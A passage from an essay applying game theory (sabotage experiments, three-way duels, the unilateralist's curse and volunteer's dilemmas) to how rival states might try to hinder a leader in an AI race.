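Players who cared only about money should have sabotaged both opponents in every round, but no sabotage rate came close to 100%. When saboteurs were anonymous, the two underdogs attacked the favourite only slightly more often than they attacked each other, and the difference could have been chance. The underdogs clearly singled out the favourite only when everyone could see who was responsible. They attacked the favourite less than when they were anonymous, but they cut their attacks on each other even more.

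Harbring and colleagues found that an underdog facing two favourites was less aggressive than one facing a single favourite, which they interpret as resignation. D might similarly see little point in hindering A if D would still be far behind B.

Players were also more likely to sabotage someone who had sabotaged them in the previous round. In the groups with two underdogs, an underdog that had been attacked once anonymously sabotaged both other players 58% of the time, compared with 33% when it knew who had attacked it. A leader that couldn't identify its attacker might punish innocent rivals too.

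The sabotage did the favourite only modest harm. By the formula in the previous section, a favourite facing two underdogs should win 47% of the time without sabotage. It won 43% of the time when saboteurs were anonymous. The underdogs weakened each other almost as much as they weakened the favourite. By the same formula, the favourite would have won 41% of the time if both underdogs had attacked only it and it had attacked both of them. If it had not fought back, all three would have had an equal chance.

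Sabotage required only 5 points in this experiment, while winning was worth an extra 1,000. The worst response a saboteur could expect was more sabotage or harder competition. States that feared a military response would have much more reason to hold back, especially if A could identify them.

### Three-way duels

A fight among three can favour the weakest if the stronger two concentrate on each other. Suppose A hits its target 80% of the time, B 60% and C 40%. Chance decides who shoots next, and the last one standing wins. A aims at B, because C would be easier to face alone, while B and C both aim at A. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives A a 30% chance of winning, B 33% and C 37%. The figures follow from who makes the first hit:

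- A does so 44% of the time and removes B. A then beats C two times in three, which gives A its 30%.
- B or C does so 56% of the time and removes A. B then beats C 60% of the time, which gives B its 33%.
- C wins in all other cases.

*Truels, or the survival of the weakest* shows that in a three-person duel, aiming at the stronger opponent is the only equilibrium when the shooting order is random. If the players take turns in a fixed order, the weakest does best to fire into the ground until one of the others is out. When A and B are equally likely to shoot first, Ferguson gives the weakest player, C, a 48% chance of surviving, against 33% for A and 19% for B. C leaves B to fight A and then gets the first shot at the survivor.

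Weakness stops being an advantage if A is much stronger than the rest. If A hits with 90% of its shots, the other two hit with 30% and 20%, and the firing order is random, A wins 53% of the time even though both others aim at it.

The strongest shooter can also survive if it and the second strongest both hold their fire. Suppose A never misses, B hits 90% of the time and C hits 80% of the time. They shoot in the order B, A, C, and all three lose if they hold their fire one after another. In the usual equilibrium, A and B shoot at each other, and A survives only 2% of the time, compared with 81% for C.

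In another equilibrium of the same game, A and B at first hold their fire, so C has to shoot at one of them. C usually aims at B, because B may respond to a miss by shooting at A. A's chance of survival rises to 75% and C's falls to 8%, while B's is 17% in both equilibria. If A and B agreed to leave each other's AI programmes alone, C and D might likewise have to confront A themselves.

These duels leave out most of what would make a state hesitate. Players face no penalty for shooting, and at most one can survive. But a state can often do better by settling for second place than by fighting until only one is left.

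### When one mistaken judgement is enough

If each of several rivals can attack the leader on its own, the one most eager to attack decides whether an attack happens. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if every rival means well, the one that attacks may be the one that most overestimates the danger the leader poses.

If each rival has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must attack, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with two rivals, 14% with three and 23% with five. The same formula applies to independent attempts to stop A, but here extra rivals make a disaster more likely.

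Suppose there is a 20% chance that A is making a bid for dominance. If it is, each rival has a 60% chance of recognising this. If it isn't, each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. Rivals attack whenever they are convinced that A is making a bid.

| Who must be convinced | Chance of attack if the bid is real | Chance of attack if it isn't | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
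| The only rival | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% | 38% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 4% |

Three rivals that waited until two of them agreed would do better than a lone rival on every measure. But a rival that was already convinced might refuse to wait, and rivals that relied on the same intelligence could all make the same mistake.

Free riding offers some protection from false alarms, because a rival that hopes somebody else will act is slower to act. But it also delays the response to a real bid for dominance. Which danger is greater depends largely on the resources an attack requires and the retaliation it risks. Perhaps no rival would launch a missile strike that the leader was sure to answer, while a cheap cyberattack that was hard to trace might tempt at least one to act on a false alarm.

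Free riding also makes it harder for rivals to learn from one another. If C hasn't attacked, B might conclude that C's spies have found nothing alarming, when C is just waiting for B to attack.

### From small games to states

States have sometimes volunteered to act against a rival when they felt especially threatened. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in September 1980 but did little damage, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981. Other countries that feared an Iraqi bomb benefited without taking part, and the UN Security Council condemned the Israeli attack. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor after the United States had declined to do so. These cases suggest that free riding doesn't always prevent action. But Iraq and Syria were much weaker than the leader in an AI race would be, and neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

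Rivals also differ in what they would gain. Only B is close enough to overtake A if A is delayed by six months, so B is the most likely to volunteer. But B would then lead, and A, C and D would all have reason to hinder B. B might therefore decide not to act, or prefer a shorter delay that left A slightly ahead.

Unlike the players in most of these games, states can negotiate and pay one another. Suppose an embargo would cost C 25 and be worth 20 to each of B, C and D. C would not impose it alone, although the three would gain a net 35 between them. If B and D each paid C 8, C's cost would fall to 9 and all three would gain. B and D might still try to avoid paying once the embargo was in place, which is one reason to agree on joint penalties in advance.

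The simple volunteer's dilemma also assumes that all players choose at once, whereas real rivals can watch one another for weeks before deciding. In the earlier example of a six-month burst of automated AI research, B needed five months to notice the burst, confirm it and attack. If B waited more than a month for C to attack first, its own attack would come too late.
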